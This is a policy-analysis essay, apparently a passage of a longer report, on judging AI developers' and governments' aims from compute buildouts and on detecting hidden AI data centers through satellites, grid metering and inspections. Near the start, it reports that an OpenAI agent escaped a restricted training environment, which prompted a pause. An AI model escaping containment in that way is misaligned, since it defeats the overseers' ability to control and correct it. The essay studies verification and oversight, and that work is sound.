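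OpenAI was still building data centers and pursuing its automated researcher when it supported the proposal, which a skeptic could reasonably see as a contradiction. The proposal did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the proposal, Downes (2026) called it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits." With those details missing, supporting the proposal required very little of OpenAI, and the company could present itself as cautious while continuing as before.

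The proposal can also be read as consistent with continued building. OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI." The limits would apply to what models can do relative to people, so a developer below the first threshold could keep expanding without breaking them. It could also use new data centers to serve customers or do safety research. If only the cautious developers slowed down, the others would overtake them, which is why OpenAI wants shared rules. Agreement may take a long time. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* stresses how hard it would be to get all the leading developers to accept a common approach.

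OpenAI's pauses offer some support for the more sympathetic reading. In September, it stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent escaped from a restricted training environment, and said this came "at a real competitive cost." *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called that month for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. But a pause after an accident is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead, so it shows only that OpenAI will accept some competitive disadvantage for safety.

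Construction can't settle the question, because OpenAI would probably keep building under either reading. Even a real restriction on its best model might not be visible from outside. Among the training workloads OpenAI analyzed, new security rules in August cut the computing given to its Astra models by 59.2% in a week. Researchers used the chips for other models instead, which offset about 85% of the reduction. Total use barely changed, so satellite images and electricity bills would not have revealed the cut.

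OpenAI would provide better evidence by naming a first limit that it might soon reach and letting outsiders check its measurements. Its future contracts would also be informative. If a developer agrees to pay for compute even when it goes unused, a long pause becomes more expensive. Paying extra for the right to delay deliveries makes it easier to stop.

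## What state-backed buildups show about national aims

A national buildup is harder to interpret than OpenAI's spending, which outsiders can compare with what its executives say they want. Many people contribute to a national buildup, and they may want different things. In China, the central government writes plans, provincial officials compete to carry them out, and companies build and use many of the data centers. An observer who spots a new data center in Inner Mongolia has to work out whose intentions it reflects.

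### The CSET watchboard

In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues at CSET (2022) tried to apply the indicator lists used in military warning to Chinese AI. They described a pilot "watchboard," a database with automatic searches that would alert analysts to Chinese progress toward "general AI." They defined general AI as software that can act autonomously in unfamiliar situations, whether or not it resembles a human mind. They tracked mainstream machine learning, AI modeled on the brain, and devices that connect brains to computers.

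They began with about 30 Chinese organizations, then added speakers at AGI conferences, staff of brain-inspired AI institutes, and authors they found in Chinese journals. They also wrote three lists:

- General indicators, such as new buildings, concentrations of compute, larger budgets, secret programs and the "disappearance" of important researchers.
- Research topics that deserved attention, such as AI safety and the simulation of whole brains.
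- Keywords in English and Chinese, which computers would regularly search for in the database, scholarly papers, news and the internet.

Most of the general indicators are weak evidence of a general-AI program, because any country with a growing AI industry will have new buildings, larger budgets and more compute. The disappearance of researchers is rarer and would be much stronger evidence. Hannas and colleagues did not estimate how often each sign appears in countries without such a program, and they acknowledged that they had no precedents to learn from.

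The keywords show how hard it is to list signs of something nobody has built. They include "brain in a vat" and "mind uploading" but no term for large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released four months later. The researchers knew about such models, since they described several Chinese ones elsewhere. The list also includes "relative strength index (RSI)," a stock-trading measure, presumably because RSI also stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves itself. Hannas and colleagues called the lists a first attempt and expected to revise them.

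The team reported one early success and one failure. The success was at Xiamen University, which had ended an AGI project in 2011 and since dropped out of a worldwide survey of such projects. In searches in 2021, the team found a new AI institute, professors who wrote about AGI, and 93 papers written jointly with researchers at Tencent. It concluded that Xiamen was moving back toward AGI, but conceded that it had not found a "hot" AGI program there. It's hard to know how unusual Xiamen was, because the team didn't report the same search for a university that nobody suspected.

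The failure was more instructive. The team had noticed two brain-mapping grants, of $10.2 million and $2.8 million, to professors at a university in Wuhan. The average grant for AI-related brain research in 2018 was about $118,000, so the researchers treated the two as outliers and left them out of their totals. They also missed the opening of a large AI computing center in the city in May 2021, and only later realized that Wuhan was becoming a major center for AI. A warning analyst looks for departures from routine, so extreme values may be the most important evidence, even though it is reasonable to leave them out when estimating the size of a typical grant.

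In 2022, the pilot still lacked a permanent owner and stable funding. Hannas and colleagues proposed a staff of 11, while China, by their account, had about 100,000 people collecting information on foreign technology. They offered to hand their methods to an American or allied organization but thought no intelligence agency was suited to run the project. Three of the four researchers wrote in May 2025 that the United States and its allies still had no reliable system for tracking Chinese AI, so the watchboard had evidently not become one.

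### A second look at Wuhan

*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes two state-backed institutes in Wuhan that openly aim for AGI. One, led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, works on large models. The other, led by Peking University, has built a "social simulator," a virtual society that its developers say can contain millions of simulated people. Officials could use it to predict the effects of policies and monitor the movement of real people. Its developers also hope that AI will become more general by learning from realistic surroundings, and Hannas and colleagues think this could offer China a route to AGI that needs less compute.

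The institutes' statements leave little doubt about their leaders' aims, but the hardware is modest. In September 2024, the AI computing center could perform 4 × 10^17 operations a second, about as many as 400 H100s and a tiny fraction of Colossus 2's total. The comparison is rough because Chinese capacity figures use different number formats, but no plausible correction would close the gap with Colossus 2. The whole city's projected total for 2025 was equivalent to about 30,000 H100s.

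The center's users also have ordinary purposes. The center reportedly served 300 companies, and the supercomputing center next door works on genome sequencing, aerospace and national defense. A city that only wanted to modernize its factories might build much the same facilities. The simulator is more unusual, but its most obvious use is controlling the local population, which is a serious concern but not a bid for military advantage over other countries.

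An observer who counted chips would hardly notice Wuhan, while one who read the institutes' websites would rank it near the top. Much of the wider disagreement about China's aims likewise comes from whether observers rely on documents or on physical infrastructure.

### Whether China is racing to AGI

Jamestown's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* bases its case for a race almost entirely on documents. Jamestown, a US research foundation, traces AGI in Chinese policy from a mention of general AI models in the 2017 national plan, through an institute that the Beijing city government backed in 2020, to local AGI competitions and subsidies. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, to "seize the decisive opportunity" in AI. That August the government published its "AI+" plan to spread AI through the economy, with goals for 2027,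 2030 and 2035. Jamestown argues that Beijing sees wide use of AI and frontier research as parts of the same strategy.

Jamestown is right that a government can want both, but it infers an AGI goal from documents that never use the term. It concedes that Xi did not mention AGI in an important 2018 speech, yet thinks the speech presupposed an ambition to build it. It also treats the AI+ plan's support for AI agents as support for "applied AGI." If putting AI in factories is evidence of a race to AGI, it is hard to imagine a pro-AI policy that would be evidence against one.

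Translation adds to the uncertainty, because the usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI. The Politburo used the term in spring 2023, but a few months later an article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, explained it as AI that can do many kinds of task, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

China's five-year plan of March 2026 is harder to dismiss because it includes a promise to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence" and a separate one to promote general-purpose large models. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, concludes that the older, milder translation of the Chinese term for AGI is no longer safe. But Qian also notes that the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI, and describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled," meaning interested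 but not convinced. The verb "explore" supports that description, since the same planners used stronger language for overcoming foreign controls on chips, where they called for "extraordinary measures."

Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) relies more on evidence from buildings. Strider sells intelligence about foreign risks, so it benefits when clients worry about hidden ties to China's military. SCSP is a nonprofit that promotes American competitiveness in AI. Strider and SCSP identified 207 Chinese AI data centers and 318 organizations that owned, ran or supplied them. Adding parent organizations brought the total to 856, of which 88 had ties to China's military, its defense industry or organizations under US restrictions.

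That is about one in ten, but the definition of a tie is broad: an organization could qualify by registering as a supplier to the military or by doing business with a company on a US restricted list. Under a similar definition, Amazon and OpenAI would count as tied to the US military. Strider and SCSP also found that 25 of the 318 organizations had done AI research with institutes linked to the Chinese military since 2017, 28 had done so with organizations in the United States, Japan or four other allied countries, and 18 had done both.

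Strider and SCSP's description of a computing center in Chengdu is more useful because it covers what the computers are for. The center's operators advertise help with military drones and combat data analysis. This is good evidence that they want military customers, and it fits procurement records showing that the Chinese military buys AI from civilian companies. It is much weaker evidence of a race to AGI, and Strider and SCSP acknowledge that the central government had no overall AGI policy when they wrote. Also, nearly half of the 207 data centers had only been announced.

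Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI. Chan (2026) argued that they wanted to use AI throughout the economy, from factories to hospitals, and were concentrating on cheaper models, wider adoption and robots. He relied on both policy documents and spending. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

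Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke reached a similar conclusion in The Wire China in September 2025. They saw no sign of a huge central investment in AGI like the Manhattan Project, and wrote that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority or target. The new five-year plan slightly weakens the second claim, but it doesn't provide an investment of that kind.

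Low Chinese spending is limited evidence of Beijing's aims, because US export controls and a shortage of capital would hold spending down even if Beijing badly wanted AGI. How China uses the chips it has is better evidence. ChinaTalk's early 2025 article, written as a debate between a believer and a skeptic, cites an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024. That would have been enough for several clusters of 100,000, but the chips were scattered among smaller clusters, many of them underused. One ministry's funding for AGI was meant to produce data centers with only 1,024 chips each. A government in a hurry to build AGI would probably have tried to concentrate its scarce chips. ChinaTalk judged that the skeptic had the stronger case, but said that a radical concentration of resources could signal a change.

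Beijing's decision about Nvidia's H200 chip is stronger evidence still. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Beijing limited imports of the H200 after Washington relaxed its own restrictions, because it wanted to protect China's chip industry. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer starts with a 30% chance that Beijing is trying to win a race to AGI within a few years. A government doing that might have a 10% chance of turning away some of the best chips it could get, compared with 50% for a government that cared more about self-reliance. The observer should then lower the 30% estimate to about 8%. The import limits are much weaker evidence against a longer race, because a government preparing for one might accept weaker models now in return for a secure supply of chips later.

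Documents can also understate ambition. Qian describes a state-backed institute in Shanghai whose AI system reportedly discovered more than 100 new designs for neural networks in two days. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported in February 2026 that AI was generating 80% of its new code. Neither organization called its work recursive self-improvement, although American developers might have. The institute described its work in terms of the government's AI+ targets.

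The evidence against a centrally directed sprint to AGI is stronger than the evidence for one. But several Chinese companies are clearly attempting frontier development, and their leaders say so. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, a summer 2026 essay in American Affairs, concludes that the central government has not settled on one approach and is supporting several. This view explains both the AGI institutes and the scattered chips better than the simplest accounts for or against a sprint.

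### Why local governments build

Local politics can produce many data centers without any national aim beyond growth. As American Affairs explains, Chinese officials earn promotion by delivering visible results in favored industries during their terms. Provinces and cities compete with vouchers that typically cover 30% to 60% of the cost of renting compute. Most vouchers are worth up to about $200,000, but Hangzhou has offered as much as $1.1 million.

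In July 2025, Xi complained that local officials kept choosing the same projects and asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and new energy vehicles. The *People's Daily* presented his remarks as a warning against debt and short-term thinking. When a leader publicly complains about a buildup, he probably didn't order all of it.

Guizhou, a mountainous and historically poor province in southwest China, has no leading AI developers. But it has cheap hydroelectric power and a mild climate, and its government has made data centers a development strategy. American Affairs estimates that more than 50 of them together have about as much AI compute as 47,000 H100s. If a province like this borrows to build, officials can take credit during their terms and leave the debt to their successors. The decision to build is then weak evidence that anyone expects the project to pay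 off, as it is when a company builds mostly with borrowed money.

National planning also favors places like Guizhou. In 2022 Beijing launched Eastern Data, Western Computing, a program to move computing from the crowded east to regions with more land and cheaper, cleaner electricity. Its eight hubs include Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, where Huawei's Horinger campus is. Patronage may have mattered too. According to Jamestown's *Strategic Snapshot*, Li Zhanshu, later Xi's chief of staff, backed early plans for western data centers, and support from other influential officials probably helped Guizhou become a hub. Hannas and colleagues noticed AI work in the provinces partly because China has sent sensitive research inland since the 1950s, but ordinary computing now goes there too.

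The builders often overestimated demand. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) cites a Beijing industry association's finding that customers were using only 34% to 41% of the racks in three western clusters, including Guizhou's. Long-distance data lines can make up 75% of the cost of a computing task. Some western centers cannot run the software that eastern customers use, and many ended up storing data instead. Property investors had joined in because they had nowhere better to put their money, and local officials wanted subsidies. The city of Zhongwei now rewards builders only after they have found customers and installed the equipment.

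An unused rack may contain no chips, so these figures don't show how many AI chips are idle. But they do make a large data center without customers less suspicious. In the earlier example of a country with few customers, an innocent government had only a 10% chance of building a large data center, so seeing one raised the probability of a dangerous project from 10% to 51%. If subsidies and promotions raise an innocent government's chance of building one to 70%, seeing one raises the probability of a dangerous project from 10% to only 13%.

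Idle capacity is also some evidence that China isn't racing to develop AI, since a government desperate for compute would try to use what it had. But it is easier to put up a data center building in Guizhou than to fill it with chips that the US won't let China buy, so some capacity might sit idle even if China were racing.

### The *Qiushi* essay

In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. The China researcher Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on LessWrong. The post also cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not a change in policy, and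 that it doesn't call for slowing down. (CSET's 2022 keyword list would not have matched the essay's term for an intelligence explosion, because it used a Chinese phrase that means "knowledge explosion.")

The essay followed an earlier sign of official concern. In September, the Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers were preparing for some of the risks that worry researchers at Anthropic. But *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Beijing has also dismissed some warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back.

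The essay is good evidence that some influential people in the Party take superintelligence seriously, which weakens the view that Chinese officials see AI only as a useful technology like electricity. The essay is much weaker evidence of what Beijing will do, because a government that believed superintelligence was possible might try to build it first, restrict it at home or negotiate with its rivals. Four days after the essay appeared, Donald Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but China's record of their meeting gives few details.

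### The DeepSeek surprise

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that could work through hard problems step by step and came much closer to the best American models than many people had expected. Trump called it a "wake-up call," and American policymakers and commentators compared it to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. American Affairs argues that commentators overstated DeepSeek's technical advances, but that their shock was evidence of complacency. Too many Americans had believed that Chinese companies could only copy, or that export controls would stop them from making breakthroughs.

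This was more a failure to recognize DeepSeek's capabilities than its aims. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, openly described AGI as the company's goal. But DeepSeek would not have stood out to anyone who measured ambition by money or data centers. Its parent company, the investment firm High-Flyer, funded it entirely, so there were no big fundraising announcements, and it used less compute than its American rivals.

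A few weeks later, Matthew Johnson argued in a Jamestown article that observers might have seen the breakthrough coming. The Strategic Snapshot summarizes his evidence. DeepSeek had set up in Beijing, near leading research institutions. In 2023 its Beijing branch was among 30 main contributors to a plan for national data-security standards, and the government had twice recognized a High-Flyer affiliate as a "high-tech enterprise." Outside experts had also noticed the companies' growing ability before R1 appeared.

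Johnson chose these signs after he knew which company had succeeded. Many Chinese technology companies have official recognition and an office in Beijing. If 200 companies had shown the same signs and two had produced a surprise, an analyst who raised the alarm about all of them would have been wrong 99% of the time. Like Grabo's indicator lists, Johnson's evidence needs a comparison with companies that showed the same signs but produced no surprise.

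The recognition from outside experts is more persuasive because it concerned DeepSeek's work. Anyone could also have examined the company's models. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe V3, which DeepSeek released in late 2024, as matching the best Western performance. An observer who tested each new model from China's lesser-known developers could have had some warning, even if only a few weeks, without knowing anything about their buildings.

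Observers who failed to anticipate DeepSeek could easily overcorrect and give Beijing too much credit. R1's presence at a data-center cluster in Wuhu doesn't show that the government's Eastern Data, Western Computing program helped create the model. Hanso lists it among the program's achievements, but local officials announced that the model was running there in February 2025, after R1 had become famous.

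### The United States as seen from Beijing

An analyst in Beijing could make a similar case against Washington. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In July 2025, the Energy Department chose four federal sites for AI data centers, including Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium for the first atomic bombs, and Savannah River, which made plutonium for nuclear weapons. That November, Trump ordered the department to combine the national laboratories' data and supercomputers into an AI platform for science. He compared the urgency and ambition of the program, called the Genesis Mission, to those of the Manhattan Project.

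| What an observer could cite | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Official language** | A five-year plan to explore paths to AGI | A presidential order comparing an AI program to the Manhattan Project |
| **Military ties** | 88 of 856 data-center stakeholders and their parent organizations | Leading AI and cloud companies that supply the Pentagon |
| **Location** | Remote western regions | Sites that once made material for nuclear weapons |
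| **Planned investment** | About $53 billion over three years by Alibaba | $650 billion in 2026 by four companies |

Someone who read documents as Jamestown does, or counted ties as Strider does, would conclude that the United States was racing harder than China. Americans familiar with these projects could offer ordinary explanations. Federal land can give companies access to power and help them avoid permit disputes, and American Affairs recommends using it for similar practical reasons. Officials often mention the Manhattan Project just to make a program sound urgent, and private investors pay for most American data centers. Chinese officials might offer equally reasonable explanations for Guizhou, and American observers should consider them just as seriously.

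An analyst in Beijing would be right to conclude that American companies are attempting frontier development, since they announce it. But the analyst might be too quick to treat the companies' aims as Washington's, especially after a career in a system where the state directs much of industry. Americans can make the same mistake about China by assuming that every Chinese company's plans come from the Party.

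US export controls are better evidence of Washington's intentions than a data center in Tennessee. They cost American companies sales, and a government would have little reason to accept that unless it wanted to slow China down. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that the Biden administration reportedly imposed its controls partly to keep a lead in AGI. But a government might want that lead because it feared what China would do with one, so the controls don't show that Washington wants to dominate other countries.

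### Building for self-reliance

Those controls also gave Beijing a strong reason to build regardless of its views on AGI. Chan calls its effort to build nearly every part of the chip supply chain at home "Manhattan Project-like," a comparison that Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke reject for AGI. Nvidia held at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but domestic suppliers had 41% in 2025.

Beijing's limits on H200 imports and its support for factories that will take years to pay off both fit the same aim. Such support would do little for a country trying to reach AGI as soon as possible.

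Most other countries can't make their own advanced chips, so for them self-reliance usually means owning data centers and models while importing the hardware. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories," each with about 100,000 advanced chips. One of these would probably have more compute than Huawei's campus at Horinger, yet an American analyst would be much less likely to suspect it of serving a dangerous project. That difference may be sensible, but it comes almost entirely from what the analyst already believes about Europe and China rather than from the chips.

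A state that seeks self-reliance can alarm its rivals even if it has no other aim, because its dependence on them had reassured them. Once China can make enough good chips at home, the United States will gain nothing by withholding American chips, whatever China's original aim was.

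## Searching for hidden AI projects

Most of the builders discussed so far worked openly, and many issued press releases. A builder that hides a data center can't advertise for customers, ordinary lenders will be wary of it, and its electricians and chip suppliers all have to keep quiet. Few commercial projects could survive that, so concealment is much better evidence of a dangerous project than size is. If half of dangerous projects would hide a large site and only 2% of other builders would (both figures are invented), learning that someone has hidden one raises the probability of a dangerous project from 10% to 74%.

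The 2% figure may be far too low in some countries. Owners of smuggled chips hide them to avoid trouble over export controls, and armed forces routinely keep many of their buildings secret. If 20% of innocent builders had such a reason for secrecy, the probability would rise only to 22%.

The bigger difficulty is that good concealment leaves little to observe. Sometimes an observer finds a sign of it, such as a front company or a warehouse that uses as much electricity as a steel mill. More often, the observer looks for undeclared compute (AI chips or data centers whose existence or use someone is concealing) and finds nothing.

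### What finding nothing shows

A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found a site had there been one. For example, if 100 of 1,000 regions each contain a hidden site, a search that detects 80% of sites and produces no false positives will find nothing in 920 regions, 20 of which have a site. Finding nothing in a region therefore lowers the probability that it has a site from 10% to 2.2%. If the search detects only 20% of sites, it will find nothing in 980 regions, 80 of which have a site, so the probability falls only to 8.2%.

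Repeating a search with the same method helps less than one might expect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a hidden site exists, and that a satellite pass would detect half of such sites with 90% probability and the other half with only 10%. One empty pass lowers the chance that a site exists from 10% to 5.3%. A second lowers it only to 4.4%, because any site the first pass missed is probably one of the hard ones to detect. An observer would usually learn more by switching to a different method, such as checking purchase records.

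### Beijing Military City

In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's army was building a compound southwest of Beijing. AsiaNews' *A military command centre 10 times larger than the Pentagon* (2025) reports that the site covers at least 1,500 acres, that drones and photographs are banned there, and that US officials expect it to serve as a wartime command center. According to Asia Times, military analysts think it includes bunkers to protect commanders from missiles.

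In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster suggests that the military compound might also hide a data center. Webster is a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and edits the newsletter China-Russia Report. He points out that the compound is huge, has room to expand and shows signs of underground construction. Its official purpose would explain the heavy security, and a nearby lake could cool the computers and partly mask their heat. He adds that training a large model works better on one big campus than on several distant ones.

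This evidence shows that a data center would fit on the site, but a command center would explain nearly all of it equally well. The army would want guards, bunkers and spare land for either one, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is close to 1.

Webster acknowledges that his own "preliminary, non-specialist review" found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the site. He adds that if the Communist Party were committed to a covert AGI program, "it would seek to conceal any evidence." That is true, but it doesn't help his case, because a lack of evidence can't make the data center more likely. If concealment were perfect, an observer would see nothing whether or not the data center existed. The likelihood ratio would be 1, and someone who initially gave the data center a 2% chance of existing should stay at 2%. If concealment were imperfect and a careful search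 had a 50% chance of finding the data center, an empty search should lower the 2% to about 1%.

The idea is testable only if someone says in advance what would count against it. Electricity supply would be a good test. Webster writes of training across hundreds of thousands or even millions of chips, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW). If the power lines and substations serving the compound could carry only 30 MW, and it had no large generators of its own, it could not be running that many chips. Heat is another possible test. A lake that absorbed hundreds of megawatts would warm up, so infrared images showing it no warmer than similar lakes nearby would count against the use Webster proposes for it. Neither result would rule out a small cluster in a bunker, but that would be a much smaller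 project than the one Webster describes.

### Ordinary sites with similar loads

When searchers have no particular site to investigate, they have to distinguish a hidden data center from all the ordinary buildings that resemble it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how this gets harder as the data center gets smaller, assuming at first that nobody is trying to hide it.

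| H100-equivalents | Steady power use | View from above | Ordinary sites that could look similar in power data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10,000** | 10 MW | Large cooling towers, which are unusual on a building this small | 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide, plus smelters, chip factories, cryptocurrency mines and big hospitals |
| **1,000** | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | Between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers, plus cold-storage warehouses and supermarkets |
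| **100** | 0.1 MW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 data centers, plus many other businesses |

The data-center counts include every site at or above each level of power use. They come from a 2023 study and are probably too low, because they leave out some company-owned and Chinese facilities.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 MW. They rely on a single image classifier, which detected every data center above that size in its sample and missed every one below it. They acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better.

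The number of similar sites matters because even a good test will flag some of them. A hypothetical test might flag 95% of hidden data centers and 1% of ordinary sites. If one hidden data center sits among 1,000 ordinary sites, the test will flag about ten ordinary ones, and each flagged site will have about a 9% chance of being the hidden one. Inspectors could visit all the flagged sites in a few weeks. With 30,000 ordinary sites, the test will flag about 300 of them, and the chance falls to 0.3%. Checking for a second, unrelated sign can make the list much shorter. For example, a small building with both cooling towers and a constant electrical load is much more unusual than one with only one of them.

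Chip sales put a rough upper limit on how many chips someone could be hiding. Of 20.2 million chips produced, 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A million H100s would nearly match Colossus 2, so this limit is not very reassuring. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding even 100,000 would be difficult, but they can't rule it out.

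They are more optimistic about tracking new chips, because so few companies make them. If governments followed every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they would have to search only for chips that had already gone missing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that data centers contain many specialized components besides chips, so those suppliers' records might also reveal a hidden site.

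### Searching through the power grid

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) is more hopeful about finding small sites, at least when a country searches its own territory. It considers a United States that has joined a treaty limiting AI training and wants to find private violators who have split a training run among many small clusters. It assumes the government can trust the grid's meters, and it leaves out electricity generated off the grid.

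The smallest cluster Parshall considers has 16 H100s, about the largest that one proposed treaty would leave unregistered. With servers and cooling, it would use about 26 kilowatts (kW) continuously, as much as 20 American homes. That much would stand out on a household meter, so the search can concentrate on businesses.

The first step is to look for businesses whose electricity use is both high and unusually steady. Parshall measures steadiness with the load factor, which is average use divided by peak use. It is typically about 0.5 for a business that closes at night and close to 1 for a cluster that never stops. Only about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kW. (Koopmanschap and Barten write that a 100 kW load would blend in among millions of US businesses, which looks like a large overestimate in light of this figure.)

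Buildings with very steady power use are rarer still. In a measured sample of buildings averaging more than 50 kW, 0.8% had a load factor (average power divided by peak power) above 0.9. If that share held for all of the roughly 492,000 such buildings, inspectors would have about 3,700 to check. A national computer model of building energy use implies only about eight. The true number is uncertain, because the sample wasn't representative and the model may smooth out the unusual buildings that matter here, but even 3,700 would be manageable.

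The second step compares meters at different levels of the grid:

unexplained load = power entering a line − customers' metered use − expected losses

Using data from the Caltech campus, Parshall found that a cluster switching on would produce a signal five to seven times the background noise left by this calculation. But Caltech uses precise billing meters, and Parshall had no comparable data from the cruder meters that utilities usually install at the start of a neighborhood line.

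BC Hydro, a Canadian utility, has already used similar methods on a large scale. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that each site used 20–40 kW, about as much as a 16-chip cluster. BC Hydro compared readings from about 9,000 devices to locate the theft and eventually cut it by more than 80%. This is encouraging, but the utility could look for discrepancies between meters because the power was stolen. If a cluster's operator paid for its electricity, there would be no discrepancy, and inspectors would have to recognize the cluster by its pattern of use.

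If a cluster shares a meter with a much larger business, the readings may not single it out, and someone has to go and look. Parshall assumes that a cluster using more than a fifth of a site's power would be noticeable, which leaves about 235,000 US sites big enough to contain a 16-chip cluster unnoticed. If inspectors visit a random fraction f of them, and k contain a cluster:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^k

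Finishing a training run of 10^26 operations within two years would take about 131 such clusters. Inspectors would then have a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster by visiting 2.3% of the sites, or about 2,650 a year. The last column below covers the hardest mix of cluster and site sizes that Parshall considered.

| Size of the hidden training run | 16-chip clusters needed | Inspections a year | Inspections a year, hardest case |
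|---|---|---|---|
| **10^25 operations** | 13 | 24,112 | 39,966 |
| **10^26 operations** | 131 | 2,649 | 6,748 |
| **10^27 operations** | 1,313 | 267 | 804 |

For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Smaller training runs require more inspections because there are fewer clusters to find by chance. This is a problem if Kaplan's figures are right, since he reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The figures in the table also depend on inspectors recognizing every cluster they visit. If they recognized only half, they would need about twice as many visits.

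If a search with a 95% chance of detecting a hidden project found nothing, it would lower a 10% probability that one exists to 0.6%. But this applies only to private projects in a country whose government wants to find them. A government hiding its own project would control the utility, the meters and the inspectors. Foreign observers of Beijing Military City can't run this search, and they would have little reason to believe China's account of the results.

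### Two searches for nuclear programs

Governments have more experience searching for secret nuclear plants than for hidden AI projects, and their record is mixed. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building an undeclared enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Western intelligence agencies had been watching the site for years. Iran had told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, about the plant only a few days before the announcement.

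Iran's Fordow enrichment plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a nuclear power station but enough to produce material for a bomb. Western governments had evidence both that Iran had hidden the plant and that its design suited a weapon better than electricity. Iran said it wanted a backup in case someone bombed its other plants. The risk was real, and American aircraft bombed Fordow itself in 2025, but it explained why Iran built inside a mountain better than why it chose that number of centrifuges.

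Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities and found no sign of a weapons program. After the war, a defector and new inspections revealed a secret enrichment effort with thousands of staff. Much of it used electromagnetic separation, an energy-intensive method from the Manhattan Project that few analysts expected anyone to revive. The earlier inspections had covered only declared material, so they had little chance of finding the program, and nobody should have taken their results as reassurance about the rest of the country. The discovery probably also made analysts too reluctant to accept a lack of evidence in 2002, when they misread the aluminum tubes.

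Both programs needed industrial plants and unusual equipment, and buying equipment creates records. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Signals in the Noise* notes that proliferators use front companies and forged documents and too often escape detection, but that they leave traces in public data. Investigators have found chip smugglers in much the same way. However, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) warns that better tools could help countries hide nuclear work as well as detect it, and that rapid progress in AI makes it very uncertain which side will gain the advantage.

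### Research that needs few chips

A hidden AI project might not need a facility as large as Fordow, at least at first. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers how governments could enforce a ban on research that makes AI more capable. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. He cites a 2025 finding by Barnett that about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less than the equivalent of eight H100s, or around 10^21 operations, to develop. A single server with eight H100s could perform that many operations in about four days at 40% of peak speed. Such a server is half the size of the smallest cluster in Parshall's study, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

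Scher compares searching for hidden AI projects with past searches for secret weapons programs and concludes that AI research looks harder to find. Chips and data centers are the only part of AI research with a notable physical footprint, and it needs relatively few of them.

However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones. A group with eight chips might discover a valuable technique, but it would need far more chips to test it properly and train a frontier model with it, and using them would make the group easier to find. It is unclear how far a hidden project could get before that point. *additional research for plan a*, which accompanies a scenario called AI 2040, reports that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

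A hidden project's researchers may be easier to find than its chips. Scher thinks a reasonable estimate is that tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI, few enough that intelligence agencies could notice if a group of them disappeared from public view. Tracking researchers will become less useful as AI systems do more of the research, because these systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than people.

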